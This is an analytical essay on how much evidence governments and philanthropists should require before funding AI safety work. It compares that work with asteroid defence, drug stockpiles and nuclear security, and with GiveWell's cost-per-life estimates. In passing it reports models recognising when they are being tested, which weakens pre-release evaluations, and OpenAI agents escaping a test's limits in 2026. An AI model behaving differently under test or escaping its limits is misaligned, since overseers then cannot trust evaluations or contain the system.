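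The evidence is much better for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and government-linked attackers were already using AI in cyberattacks, so Casado's remark about minimal effects is out of date at least for that risk. For risks from future systems, they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice, partly because more models can now tell when they are being tested.

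California eventually dealt with the dilemma by requiring information from the industry. After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a signatory of the 2024 article. The group recommended "requirements on industry to publish information about their systems", according to *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*. Wiener's office said this advice heavily influenced his next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

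SB 53 makes the largest developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, release a report with each new advanced model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require outside audits or a way to shut models down, and it doesn't forbid releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The law is close to what Casper and his co-authors recommended. It should produce better evidence about the hazard, but a company can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

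This approach now has support well beyond California. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, says policymakers could greatly help research by setting up ways for developers to report such information.

### A trial with 153 novices

Some claims about AI risk can be tested in a trial. Researchers can test Casado's question about marginal risk by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. For example, a trial could examine whether AI could help a beginner make a biological weapon. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a beginner might still be unable to use such advice in a laboratory.

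In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

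Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

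The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit on the core tasks. Hong's team had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete them, but only 6.6% did. By the standard formula for trial size, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 320 people in each group. Still, about 19 in 20 people in the AI group failed to complete the core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory, simplified tasks and unfiltered models.

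The results are much weaker evidence about newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that wrong advice, as well as a lack of practical skill, had held many of them back. The models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger benefit. That prediction is reasonable, but old transcripts can't confirm it, because people given correct advice may still fail at the practical work.

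Results from computer-based tasks are a poor guide to laboratory performance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, but none of the tasks involved laboratory work. Hong's team also warns against treating its trial as a worst-case estimate. The trial tested beginners working alone, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same models.

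The trial also shows why governments can't wait for trial results before every decision. It ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. If governments required a trial of each new model, they would usually be relying on results for an older one.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that might be expected to welcome a reassuring result, helped fund the trial. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance and kept the assessors blind, which helps protect the result from a funder's influence. The same design could also test safety filters by giving one group models with the filters on and another group models with them off.

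### Research, disclosure and restriction

Much of the dispute is easier to settle once we ask which policy the evidence is meant to justify. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A research programme costing $10 million would break even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by 1 in a million. Disclosure rules that cost companies $100 million would have to lower the probability by 1 in 100,000, and a delay to new models that cost the economy $50 billion would have to lower it by 1 in 200. These figures are invented, but restrictions will usually cost far more than research, so they need stronger evidence.

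Research is justified if the hazard is plausible and the findings could change a decision. Most critics accept something like this. Casado calls for thorough research on marginal risk, and Lofgren supported SB 1047's plan to provide public computing power for research. A disclosure rule needs a further reason, which is that companies have important information outsiders can't otherwise get. Bing Chat is a small example, and the case for disclosure is stronger for tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

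Restrictions should require stronger evidence, because they can keep useful products from people and may be hard to reverse. Officials need evidence about the hazard and a reason to think the restriction would reduce it. But requiring proof would be too strict, because a catastrophe may also be irreversible. SB 1047 was controversial partly because it combined process rules, such as safety plans, with a restriction on releasing models. Its supporters could therefore describe it as paperwork and its opponents as a brake on innovation.

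Policymakers can agree in advance on what evidence would trigger a restriction. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, recommends "if-then commitments", which require a developer to adopt particular safeguards if, and only if, tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability. People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe can still agree on such a rule, and anyone who asks for more evidence has to say what evidence would be enough. But the rule depends on reliable tests, and a model that behaves differently when it detects a test could pass without being safe.

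In 2026 Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois went further and asked the leading AI companies to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development, with outsiders checking compliance, as Capitol Releases reported. The lawmakers called recent behaviour by AI models a "warning shot". Such incidents are evidence of a hazard, but the case for slowing down also depends on whether the companies would honour the agreement and whether developers who had not signed it would overtake them.

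## Why governments and philanthropists set different bars

Even critics of AI regulation don't insist on randomized trials. Among funders, the charity evaluator GiveWell comes closest to insisting on them, but it has recommended programmes that it thought might well have no effect, and one of its largest backers also funds AI safety research.

### From a trial to a price per life

GiveWell (2026) compares every programme with giving cash to people who live on about $2.15 a day. Since May 2026, a programme has had to do at least six times as much good per dollar as the cash does to qualify for a grant.

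Insecticide-treated mosquito nets are one of its best-known recommendations. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) works through the numbers for Uganda:

1. It costs $22.15 to get one more child under five sleeping under a net, so $1 million covers about 45,000 children.
2. Each net gives about two years of protection, which makes roughly 90,000 child-years.
3. Without nets, malaria and the illnesses it worsens would kill 0.64% of these children each year.
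4. Nets cut those deaths by 51%. This figure starts from pooled randomized trials, in which handing out nets reduced malaria cases by 45%. GiveWell lowers it for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, and it probably ends up higher because some people in the trials didn't use their nets.
5. The $1 million therefore prevents about 295 deaths, at around $3,400 each.

GiveWell uses moral weights to compare saved lives with higher incomes. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1, and preventing a young child's death from malaria counts as 116. On that scale, preventing the 295 deaths is enough to make the nets about ten times as good as the benchmark. GiveWell then adds other benefits, such as higher earnings in adulthood, and subtracts about a third because other funders might have bought the nets anyway. The final estimate is 15.5 times the benchmark, or about $5,000 per death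 prevented. GiveWell's guide (2021, since updated) puts the average cost of saving a life between 2022 and 2024 at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements and $5,500 for nets.

The estimate for malaria nets depends less on trials than GiveWell's reputation suggests. For each input, GiveWell's staff give a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the true value. Varying only the nets' effect on deaths, which the trials measured, puts the final estimate between 14 and 17 times the benchmark. Varying only the malaria death rate puts it between 8 and 21 times, and varying only what other funders would have done puts it between 10 and 20. Nearly a third of the main benefits come from higher incomes later in life, which GiveWell estimated from two studies of old malaria eradication campaigns, discounting their results by 70%. GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough".

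GiveWell also discounts the results of trials that it doubts would replicate. A trial in Kenya found that giving children deworming pills raised their later incomes by around 10%. According to *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, GiveWell had expected an effect of about 1%, and the trial raised its best guess only to 1.4%, a discount of 87% from the measured effect. But the pills are so cheap that GiveWell still rated them 5 to 10 times as cost-effective as giving cash, while accepting a fairly high chance that they did nothing. It wrote that it "isn't seeking certainty". It later dropped the deworming charities from its top list because the evidence was too uncertain, although Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reports that it still considered them highly cost-effective. So GiveWell itself sets a stricter bar for the charities it features most prominently.

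### Betting on rare successes

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began as a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). As Open Philanthropy, it described its approach as hits-based giving, which means backing projects that will probably fail, since a few enormous successes could make up for the rest. On this view, a grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths is no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

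A hits-based funder doesn't insist on strong evidence, partly because such evidence takes years and money to produce. By the time an idea has strong evidence behind it, other funders are usually already supporting it. The standard example of a hit is the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution and much larger harvests in poor countries.

Examples like this show that hits happen, but not how often. People remember the Green Revolution and forget the grants that failed, so a list of successes can't show whether hits-based funders do well on average. Success is even harder to judge when the goal is to prevent a catastrophe. Start-up investors eventually learn which companies made money, and anyone could see that harvests had grown, but a funder who prevents a catastrophe may never find out.

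Coefficient Giving (2025), which has funded AI safety since 2015, says that formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants are less useful when the goal is hard to measure, such as a lower risk of bioterrorism. In those areas it relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and rankings of possible grants. It also funds work whose results are easier to measure. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that it would give $1 billion to that work in 2026, up from the $175 million it had first promised. Much of the money for both kinds of work comes from the same couple, so it is too simple to say that philanthropists are stricter than governments. That still leaves the question of why governments so often pay for protection that a funder like GiveWell would turn down.

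### Duty and public goods

One possible reason is that a state has a duty to protect its citizens, while a donor has no comparable duty to any particular country's citizens. The state taxes its citizens and doesn't let them raise their own armies, so it has to deal with dangers they can't handle alone. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) call alleviating disaster one of government's most important functions in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*.

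The duty to protect people helps explain how much governments will spend to prevent a death. An American agency that values preventing a death at $11.8 million will approve spending more than 2,000 times what GiveWell pays to save a life in Uganda. But the duty is not evidence that a particular measure works. Britain's health department had good reason to prepare for pandemic flu, but that was no reason to believe Tamiflu would cut deaths by 40% to 50%. If anything, officials should be more careful about what works when they spend other people's money on those people's safety.

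Protection from a catastrophe is often a public good, meaning that it benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and is worth $1 to each of the world's 8 billion people. It is worth buying, but nobody will buy it alone, and each person can hope that others will pay. Taxation solves this problem within a country.

Government funding doesn't solve the public-goods problem between countries. The measure is worth only about $340 million to Americans, so a government that counted only its own citizens would refuse to pay the full cost. Coefficient Giving makes a similar point about research, where even large countries capture only a small portion of the global benefit. It also argues that safety work is a classic case for philanthropy, because AI companies gain from advancing the technology while other people bear much of the risk. The public-goods argument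 is therefore a reason for someone, sometimes a philanthropist, to pay when markets won't, but it has no bearing on how much evidence the payer should want.

### What else the money could buy

For a donor who can give anywhere in the world, the bar is opportunity cost, the good that the same money would do elsewhere. An American agency could justify spending $10 million to prevent one death. But if bed nets prevent a death for $5,000, a donor's $10 million grant for something else has to prevent about 2,000 deaths to match them.

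That is a demand for more good per dollar, though people often mistake it for a demand for better evidence. For a donor who cares only about expected deaths, weak evidence is a reason to discount the claimed benefit. If the donor applied the same 87% discount that GiveWell applied to deworming, the $10 million grant could still compete with nets, but only if its advocates claimed that it would prevent more than 15,000 deaths.

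GiveWell's threshold also depends on its budget. GiveWell (2026) sets it at a level where it expects to be able to fund everything above it, and lowered it from eight times the benchmark to six as its expected funding grew. The threshold is a way to ration a limited budget rather than a standard of proof, which would not be relaxed because more money had come in.

Governments face opportunity costs too, since the money for an asteroid telescope could pay for ambulances or vaccines, which also protect citizens. Ministers can't normally spend a defence budget in a country like Uganda, where saving a life costs less, so it is reasonable for them to accept a higher cost per life than GiveWell does. They have less excuse for not comparing the telescope with the ambulances. Separate departments and committees control separate budgets, and often nobody makes the comparison.

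### Scale, feedback and blame

Donors also differ from states in how much they can buy. At GiveWell's average prices, $5,500 pays for about 900 nets and saves one life. The same sum would pay for about 1/290,000 of NASA's NEO Surveyor telescope, and part of a telescope is useless unless others buy the rest. A small donor can sensibly prefer nets for that reason alone. But the argument doesn't apply to the largest philanthropists, since $1 billion would cover well over half of the telescope's cost. It also doesn't apply to much research, because a grant for one scientist's salary can be useful by itself.

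A better reason for charities to want trials is that they get little feedback. A company goes bankrupt if nobody buys from it, but Coefficient Giving points out that philanthropy has no such mechanism to move money towards what works. A family in Uganda can't vote GiveWell out, and an American donor won't see whether the family's bed nets arrived. Trials and published calculations provide some of the missing feedback. GiveWell has also begun reviewing past grants, usually two or three years after making them.

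Accountability to voters is a weak reason for governments to require less evidence than philanthropists do before spending on catastrophe prevention. Voters can remove a government that fails to protect them, and for problems like potholes and hospital queues, this is a tolerable substitute for proof in advance. It hardly works for rare catastrophes, because a long quiet period is almost no evidence of success, which leaves governments with feedback as poor as any charity's.

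Funders are also punished for different mistakes. A minister who refuses to stockpile drugs before a pandemic may be blamed for the rest of their career, while one whose stockpile expires unused faces, at worst, a critical report from the auditors. GiveWell risks its reputation if a programme it recommended turns out not to work. Coefficient Giving answers mainly to a couple who have agreed to take risks, so it can tolerate more failures than a minister or GiveWell can.

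Some of this tolerance is reasonable. If doing nothing could lead to 100,000 deaths and a mistaken purchase would cost £100 million, officials should accept a fairly high chance of wasting the money. But the blame a minister faces may depend little on the harm done, and a minister can escape it by buying something that looks like protection, whether or not it works.

### Crises and lobbying

One purely political explanation is that governments spend on whatever has frightened people most recently. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 a person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. With grants to fire departments included, most of them related to terrorism, spending rose from $1.75 to $3.55. Floods and earthquakes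 had not become less likely, but the September 11 attacks had changed what officials worried about, much as the Berlin crisis had briefly won Congress over to fallout shelters.

Companies and agencies also lobby for programmes that pay them. Emergent BioSolutions, which makes the American anthrax vaccine, lobbied in Washington for years while the Strategic National Stockpile was its main customer. An agency has a similar interest when it commissions a study of a programme it would run, as the civil defence agency did in 1978. The vaccine may still be worth buying, but a purchase that follows a lobbying campaign is poor evidence that officials weighed it against the alternatives.

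### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra studied whether voters encourage governments to prepare, using county results from American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. For each election, they added up federal spending in the county over the previous three years, separating relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time, so lasting differences between counties could not explain the results, and they adjusted for national swings.

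Increasing disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote, at a cost of roughly $27,000 for each extra vote. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not, for example, grants to local governments for clearing debris. Over roughly this period, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness.

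They also estimated the value of preparedness by comparing the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in that spending, about $6.7 million nationally, was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 over one four-year cycle. They estimated that each dollar saved about $15 when later years were included, assuming 4% interest and defences that lose 6% of their value a year.

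The $15 figure is much less precise than it looks. Statistical error alone gives a range of about $3 to $27. The conversion into dollars is also rough, because nearly two thirds of the observations had no preparedness spending and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Healy and Malhotra also point out that $15 is an average, so if the government had already built the most urgent flood defences, the next dollar would save less.

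Even so, this is real evidence that preparedness works, obtained without a trial. It was available because ordinary disasters are common. In 95% of the observations, at least one event had done $50,000 or more of damage within three years. Nobody could do a similar study of nuclear war, and a good return on flood defences doesn't show that a programme against some other catastrophe would be worth its cost.

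Later researchers have questioned whether voters are indifferent to prevention. Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021, and 69% said the government should put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% chose relief. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. These governors gained 3.3 times as much support from spending more on prevention as from spending more on relief. In real referendums on disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of 11, slightly above the usual approval rate. Eleven votes are too few to show that the difference is meaningful, but they suggest that people will pay for prevention when asked.

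Both studies can be right. Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had done, but real voters may never hear about a strengthened levee, while a relief cheque is hard to miss. Politicians may also misjudge the public. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, from the climate policy group 2035 Initiative, reports that legislators typically think people care more about help after a disaster than about preparation.

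Voters may also have an evidence bar. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023) reports a survey experiment in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. People chose between imaginary candidates for parliament and gave them more credit for trying to provide relief than for trying to prepare. When people learned that the preparations had worked, they valued preparation about as much as effective relief. They seem to have doubted that preparation would work, and an official who can't show that it does has trouble answering that doubt.

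Such doubts can be rational. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters know that politicians spend too little on prevention but re-elect them anyway. As Hartmann explains it, politicians in the model know more than voters about whether prevention is needed, and some can profit from the spending, so a voter may take a large prevention budget as a sign of corruption. There is little sign so far that real voters reason this way. Hartmann found no evidence that worries about corruption explained the results in Malawi, and the Americans whom Gilens and colleagues surveyed didn't find corruption a very persuasive reason to prefer relief.

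### Explanations and justifications

Fear after an attack may explain why a government paid for a measure without good evidence, but it gives no one else a reason to do the same. One way to tell an explanation from a justification is to ask whether it would still persuade an official who had no election to win and no lobbyists to please. Such an official would accept the duty to protect citizens as a reason for the state to pay, and opportunity cost as a reason for a donor to require more good per dollar, but wouldn't accept either as evidence that a doubtful measure works.

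Weak evidence can be enough to act on when waiting for better evidence would do more harm than funding the wrong thing. This applies equally to governments and philanthropists, so it doesn't justify different standards of evidence.

Politics can lead governments to spend too little as well as too much. A frightened legislature may pay for useless shelters, while flood defences that would repay their cost several times over go unbuilt because nobody notices them. A government's budget is therefore a poor guide to what is worth funding, and anyone who cites a government programme as a precedent has to show that there were good reasons to fund it.

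## Do the precedents justify funding AI safety without trials?

A measure isn't worth funding just because a government once paid for something like it. But a defender of AI safety can build a more careful argument from the same history:

1. Governments fund catastrophe prevention without trials.
2. It is reasonable for them to do so.
3. AI safety work resembles the programmes they fund in the ways that matter.
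4. What is reasonable for a government is reasonable for a donor.
5. Therefore, it is too strict to require trials of AI safety.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find fault with one of the premises.

### What "without trials" means

No government has ever run a trial of whether a measure prevents a catastrophe, because such a trial is impossible, but governments have often had trials of something narrower. Roche tested Tamiflu on thousands of people with ordinary flu, and researchers gave tecovirimat to 359 healthy volunteers before the FDA approved it. So governments don't demand a trial of the whole chain from a measure to an avoided disaster, but this history doesn't show that they do without experiments where experiments are possible.

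A donor shouldn't ask an AI safety group to prove in a trial that its work prevents catastrophes, but can fairly ask the group to test the parts of its work that it can. For example, the group might test whether a safety filter stops beginners from getting help with a biological weapon. Such tests are often easier in AI than elsewhere, since a researcher can attack the same safeguard thousands of times without hurting anyone, while NASA needed years and a spacecraft to hit one asteroid. A lack of these tests is therefore a worse sign in AI safety than in asteroid defence.

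### When it is reasonable to pay

Fear and lobbying explain some government spending on catastrophe prevention, so each case needs to be checked to see whether the spending was reasonable. The case for the asteroid search is strong, because the search was worth the money on every plausible estimate NASA had in 2003.

The first $400 million for Nunn-Lugar also passes a break-even test, although nobody ran one at the time. Suppose a stolen warhead would have killed 100,000 Americans and officials valued each life at $10 million. The loss would be $1 trillion, so the spending would break even if it lowered the chance of such an attack by 1 in 2,500. That was easy to believe when the Soviet Union was falling apart and thousands of its warheads were outside Russia.

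The $250 million that American officials requested for shelters in 1951 is harder to defend, because they couldn't say what it would buy. Britain's Tamiflu stockpile falls in between. A modest stockpile was probably a fair gamble given what officials knew, but they greatly overestimated the benefits.

None of these programmes had a trial of its final outcome, so the lack of a trial doesn't distinguish the good decisions from the bad ones. Funding was reasonable when a trial was impossible, other evidence made the benefit likely enough to justify the price, and waiting would have been harmful. Advocates of AI safety who cite the good decisions still have to show that AI safety meets those conditions.

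### Refusals and failures are precedents too

A list of precedents such as asteroid surveys, drug stockpiles and warhead dismantling includes only programmes that governments agreed to fund. But Congress cut the 1951 shelter request to a fraction, the House Appropriations Committee didn't believe President Reagan's evacuation plan would work, and nuclear regulators rejected filters their own staff had recommended. If a decision to fund counts as a sign that the evidence was good enough, a refusal should count as a sign that it wasn't. Politics influenced the refusals too, so neither kind of decision is strong evidence unless we know the reasons for it.

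Even for asteroids, the US government accepted the case for a search in 2005 but for years didn't pay for the telescope that the search needed. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that astronomers had found about 45% of the near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres by April 2025, up from 24% in 2014. The legal deadline for finding 90% had passed more than four years earlier. In May 2025, one full-time civil servant oversaw the planetary defence office. Underfunding had also delayed the planned launch of the telescope, NEO Surveyor, from 2026 to 2028 and raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

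A measure against a disaster that never comes can't visibly fail, so any list of precedents may also include some that would have been useless. Better evidence arrived later in four cases. In three of them (tecovirimat, Tamiflu and the tsunami risk from asteroids), it made the programme look less valuable than its supporters had assumed. In the fourth, the DART test beat its target, but NASA had set that target low. Four cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest that a funder who relies on indirect evidence should expect the real benefit to be smaller than the estimate, sometimes much smaller.

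### How similar is AI safety?

The programmes differ a good deal in what their funders could know:

| Programme | Hazard evidence | Efficacy evidence | Component tests | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid defence | Strong for how often impacts happen, weak for their worldwide effects | Strong for searching, weak for stopping large asteroids | A spacecraft moved a small asteroid | Steady: discoveries, close passes, small impacts |
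| Drug stockpiles | Strong for pandemic flu, weak for a smallpox attack | Indirect: animals, ordinary flu, mpox | Many, including trials in patients | Occasional: outbreaks of related diseases |
| Nuclear security | Known thefts of material, no known rate of attacks | Nobody can steal a destroyed missile, but the effect on attacks is unknown | Inspections and exercises | Patchy: seizures and arrests |
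| Fallout shelters | Well-measured weapons effects, unknown chance of war | Attack models with disputed assumptions | Tests of shielding and construction | Almost none without a war |
| AI safety | Observed misuse and incidents, disputed chance of catastrophe | Some for current safeguards, little for future systems | Attacks on safeguards, trials with novices | Frequent for flaws and incidents, none for catastrophe |

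Asteroids make a poor precedent for AI safety because they have a base rate. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, an 18-metre meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 with the force of about 30 atomic bombs and injured more than 1,000 people. Astronomers can place that event on the same curve of size against frequency as larger, rarer impacts. AI has small accidents too, such as the OpenAI agents that escaped the limits of a test in July 2026, but nobody knows how many such accidents to expect for each catastrophe, or whether the two are related. The rate of asteroid impacts also hardly changes from century to century, while the risk from AI depends largely on systems that companies haven't built yet.

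A defender of AI safety can reply that governments have paid for prevention without a base rate before. In 1991 nobody had ever confirmed the theft of a nuclear warhead, and Congress funded Nunn-Lugar anyway. This is correct, and it makes nuclear security the better comparison. In both fields the aim is to prevent an event, so success is invisible, and people might adapt to a safeguard. One part of AI safety, guarding a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make it work) against thieves, is much like guarding a warhead store.

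But anyone could see in 1991 how dismantling weapons would reduce the danger, and AI safety work often lacks such a clear mechanism. Officials knew where most of the dangerous objects were and that a dismantled warhead could not destroy a city. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI can't point to an object whose removal would end the danger. Destroying a missile is also permanent, whereas a safeguard that works on one model needs testing again on the next. In this respect AI safety is closer to Nunn-Lugar's work with foreign laboratories, where progress was hardest to measure.

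Some AI safety work also shares the problems of fallout shelters. Its value may depend on assumptions about how a future system would behave, which no one can check in advance. It could also increase the danger. Critics of civil defence feared that leaders with good shelters would take more risks, and a company that trusts its safeguards may similarly release a system it would otherwise have held back. Nobody has shown that this effect is large, but the possibility means that advocates can't assume the worst outcome of a safety grant is wasted money.

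How closely AI safety work resembles the precedents therefore depends on the kind of work. Testing new models for dangerous abilities is most like the asteroid search. Components of safeguards against misuse have been tested, some of them well. For methods meant to control systems far more capable than today's, the evidence that they work is about as weak as it was for shelters. A donor who accepts the precedent for one of these kinds of work has no reason yet to accept it for the others.

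### A government's test and a charity's price

A donor who accepts all of this for some piece of AI safety work might still refuse to fund it, because the same money could do more good elsewhere. The asteroid search shows how this can happen even to a programme with excellent evidence.

The cheapest search that met NASA's 2003 goal would have cost $236 million and reduced expected casualties from about 300 a year to about 30. If that benefit lasted 50 years, the cost per expected casualty prevented would be

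$$\frac{\$236\text{ million}}{270 \times 50} \approx \$17{,}500$$

Without the tsunami share, which NASA used as a stand-in for property damage, the cost rises to about $37,000. By comparison, GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for $3,500 to $5,500 on average.

A programme can easily pass a government's cost-benefit test and still cost far more per life saved than a charity. NASA valued each casualty at about $1.7 million, including lost infrastructure. At that value, the search was worth 46 to 97 times its cost, but it would still have cost three to eleven times as much per life saved as the charities do.

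The $17,500 is a rough figure, and it moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Cost per expected casualty prevented |
|---|---|
| None | $17,500 |
| Tsunamis left out | $37,000 |
| Future benefits discounted at 3% a year | $34,000 |
| Deflection works half the time | $35,000 |
| Prices adjusted for inflation since 2003 | About $31,000 |
| Benefits last 100 years | $8,700 |
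| 2017 estimates of hazard and cost | $150,000 to $400,000 |

The search looks cheaper only over a longer horizon, and even then it costs more than the charities. The last row uses the later estimate by Stokes and colleagues, in which a search costing $750 million to $2 billion would prevent about 100 casualties a year. All of these figures assume that the full benefit starts at once, which makes the search look better than it is.

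The calculation also leaves out the cost of deflecting an asteroid, but the expected cost is small unless governments keep a spacecraft permanently ready. On the 2003 figures, the chance that a hazardous object wider than 140 metres will hit within 50 years is about 1 in 120, so a $5 billion mission would add only about $42 million to the expected cost.

GiveWell's side of the comparison is uncertain too. Two grants it made for malaria medicine in March 2024 cost about $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. A new programme would also replace a funder's least effective grant, so that grant is the relevant comparison. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered opportunities at least eight times as good as its benchmark, while its average grant was about 16 times as good. If life-saving grants followed the same pattern, the least effective ones would save a life for roughly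 $7,000 to $11,000. That narrows the gap considerably but doesn't close it.

### The first telescope and the last

Averages can also hide how much of an expensive programme's benefit a cheaper version would provide. One of the cheapest systems that NASA considered in 2003 was a single 1-metre telescope in Hawaii, at $31.6 million including ten years of operation. The study's estimated returns imply that it would have reduced expected casualties by about 190 a year. Three 4-metre telescopes, at $233.5 million, would have reduced them by about 260 a year.

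Over 50 years, the small telescope would have cost around $3,300 per casualty prevented, or about $5,800 in today's prices, which is close to what GiveWell's charities spend. The larger system would have cost another $202 million and prevented only about 70 more casualties a year, at roughly $60,000 each in 2003 prices. On the 2003 estimates, a donor comparing asteroid detection with bed nets could sensibly have paid for the small telescope and left the extra spending to governments.

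Astronomers have already done much of the cheap work of finding dangerous asteroids. Stokes and colleagues estimated that asteroids would cause about 2,500 expected casualties a year if none of the dangerous ones had been found, and that 180 a year would remain in 2023. Earlier surveys had therefore removed, or were about to remove, more than nine tenths of the risk.

This helps the case for AI safety in one way. A young field may still have cheap work left to do, as the asteroid search did in the 1990s, so a donor can learn little about an early grant from the poor value of the latest telescope. But astronomers could estimate how much of the risk each telescope would remove, because they knew roughly how many asteroids were left to find. AI safety researchers have no such count, so they can't show that the next grant would be as good value as the small telescope.

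### Requiring a trial or requiring good value

A funder who turns down an AI safety programme may require a trial showing that it works, or may require that it be expected to do at least as much good per dollar as the alternatives, on whatever evidence there is.

The precedents are a strong argument against requiring trials. If a trial is impossible and a programme has a good chance of preventing great harm cheaply, it is a mistake to refuse funding because there is no trial. This applies to donors as well as governments, since who pays doesn't affect whether a trial is possible.

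But the precedents don't remove the need to show good value, because the governments that funded them seldom compared them with anything outside their own field. The programme with the best evidence is a reason to require good value. NASA's 2003 team recommended a search that "eliminates the maximum amount of statistical risk per dollar of investment", although it compared only one telescope with another.

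A society facing several catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would be worth its cost (Martin and Pindyck 2015). For example, people might be willing to give up 60% of their consumption to avert either of two disasters, and each might cost 55% to avert. Each project passes a cost-benefit test alone, but the two together would cost 110% of consumption, which is impossible. Programmes as small as an AI safety institute don't strain a whole economy, but they do compete for limited budgets. The package that Shulman and Thornley propose returns about $1.60 per dollar on their cautious assumptions, so a minister who could get $5 per dollar from another programme should fund that first.

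GiveWell, the best-known funder in evidence-based charity, comes closer to requiring good value than to requiring trials. *Our Top Charities* rates the evidence for vitamin A supplements as "very strong", one grade below the "exceptionally strong" evidence for GiveWell's other three top programmes, yet the supplements save lives at the lowest average cost of the four. In 2025 GiveWell directed $303 million, or 71% of its funds, to programmes outside its top charities. It used to suggest its Top Charities Fund to donors who wanted the most certainty, but now recommends the All Grants Fund, which supports whatever GiveWell thinks will have the highest impact. A donor who insists on a trial for every grant is therefore stricter than GiveWell.

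AI safety grants can, in theory, be good value for money. At $5,500 per life, a $10 million grant to a bed-net charity would save about 1,800 people. An AI safety grant of the same size would save as many on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 4.4 million, even counting only the 8 billion people alive today. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, and 3% among AI experts. If the superforecasters' estimate is right, the grant would have to remove about one part in 17,000 of the risk. If the true risk is a thousand times smaller, the grant would have to remove about 6% of it, which is hard to believe of any $10 million grant. Nobody can measure an effect of one part in 17,000, so the comparison with bed nets depends on how far the donor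 trusts the forecasters and the reasoning behind the grant.

This gives donors one good reason to prefer programmes with trials. Suppose that 1,000 possible grants would each prevent 100 deaths, and that the estimates are accurate for 990 of them but ten times too high for the rest. A donor who funds the ten grants with the highest estimates will expect to prevent 10,000 deaths but will prevent only 1,000. Errors that large are most likely in proposals with weak evidence, so a donor who always funds the highest estimates will tend to choose the proposals that are most overestimated.

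A person with an evening to choose a charity may be right to stick to programmes with trials. A foundation with a research staff can instead reduce its estimate of each programme's effect according to how weak the evidence is, then fund whatever still looks best. GiveWell, for example, cut the measured effect of deworming by 87%. For AI safety, though, there isn't yet a good basis for deciding how much to cut the estimates.
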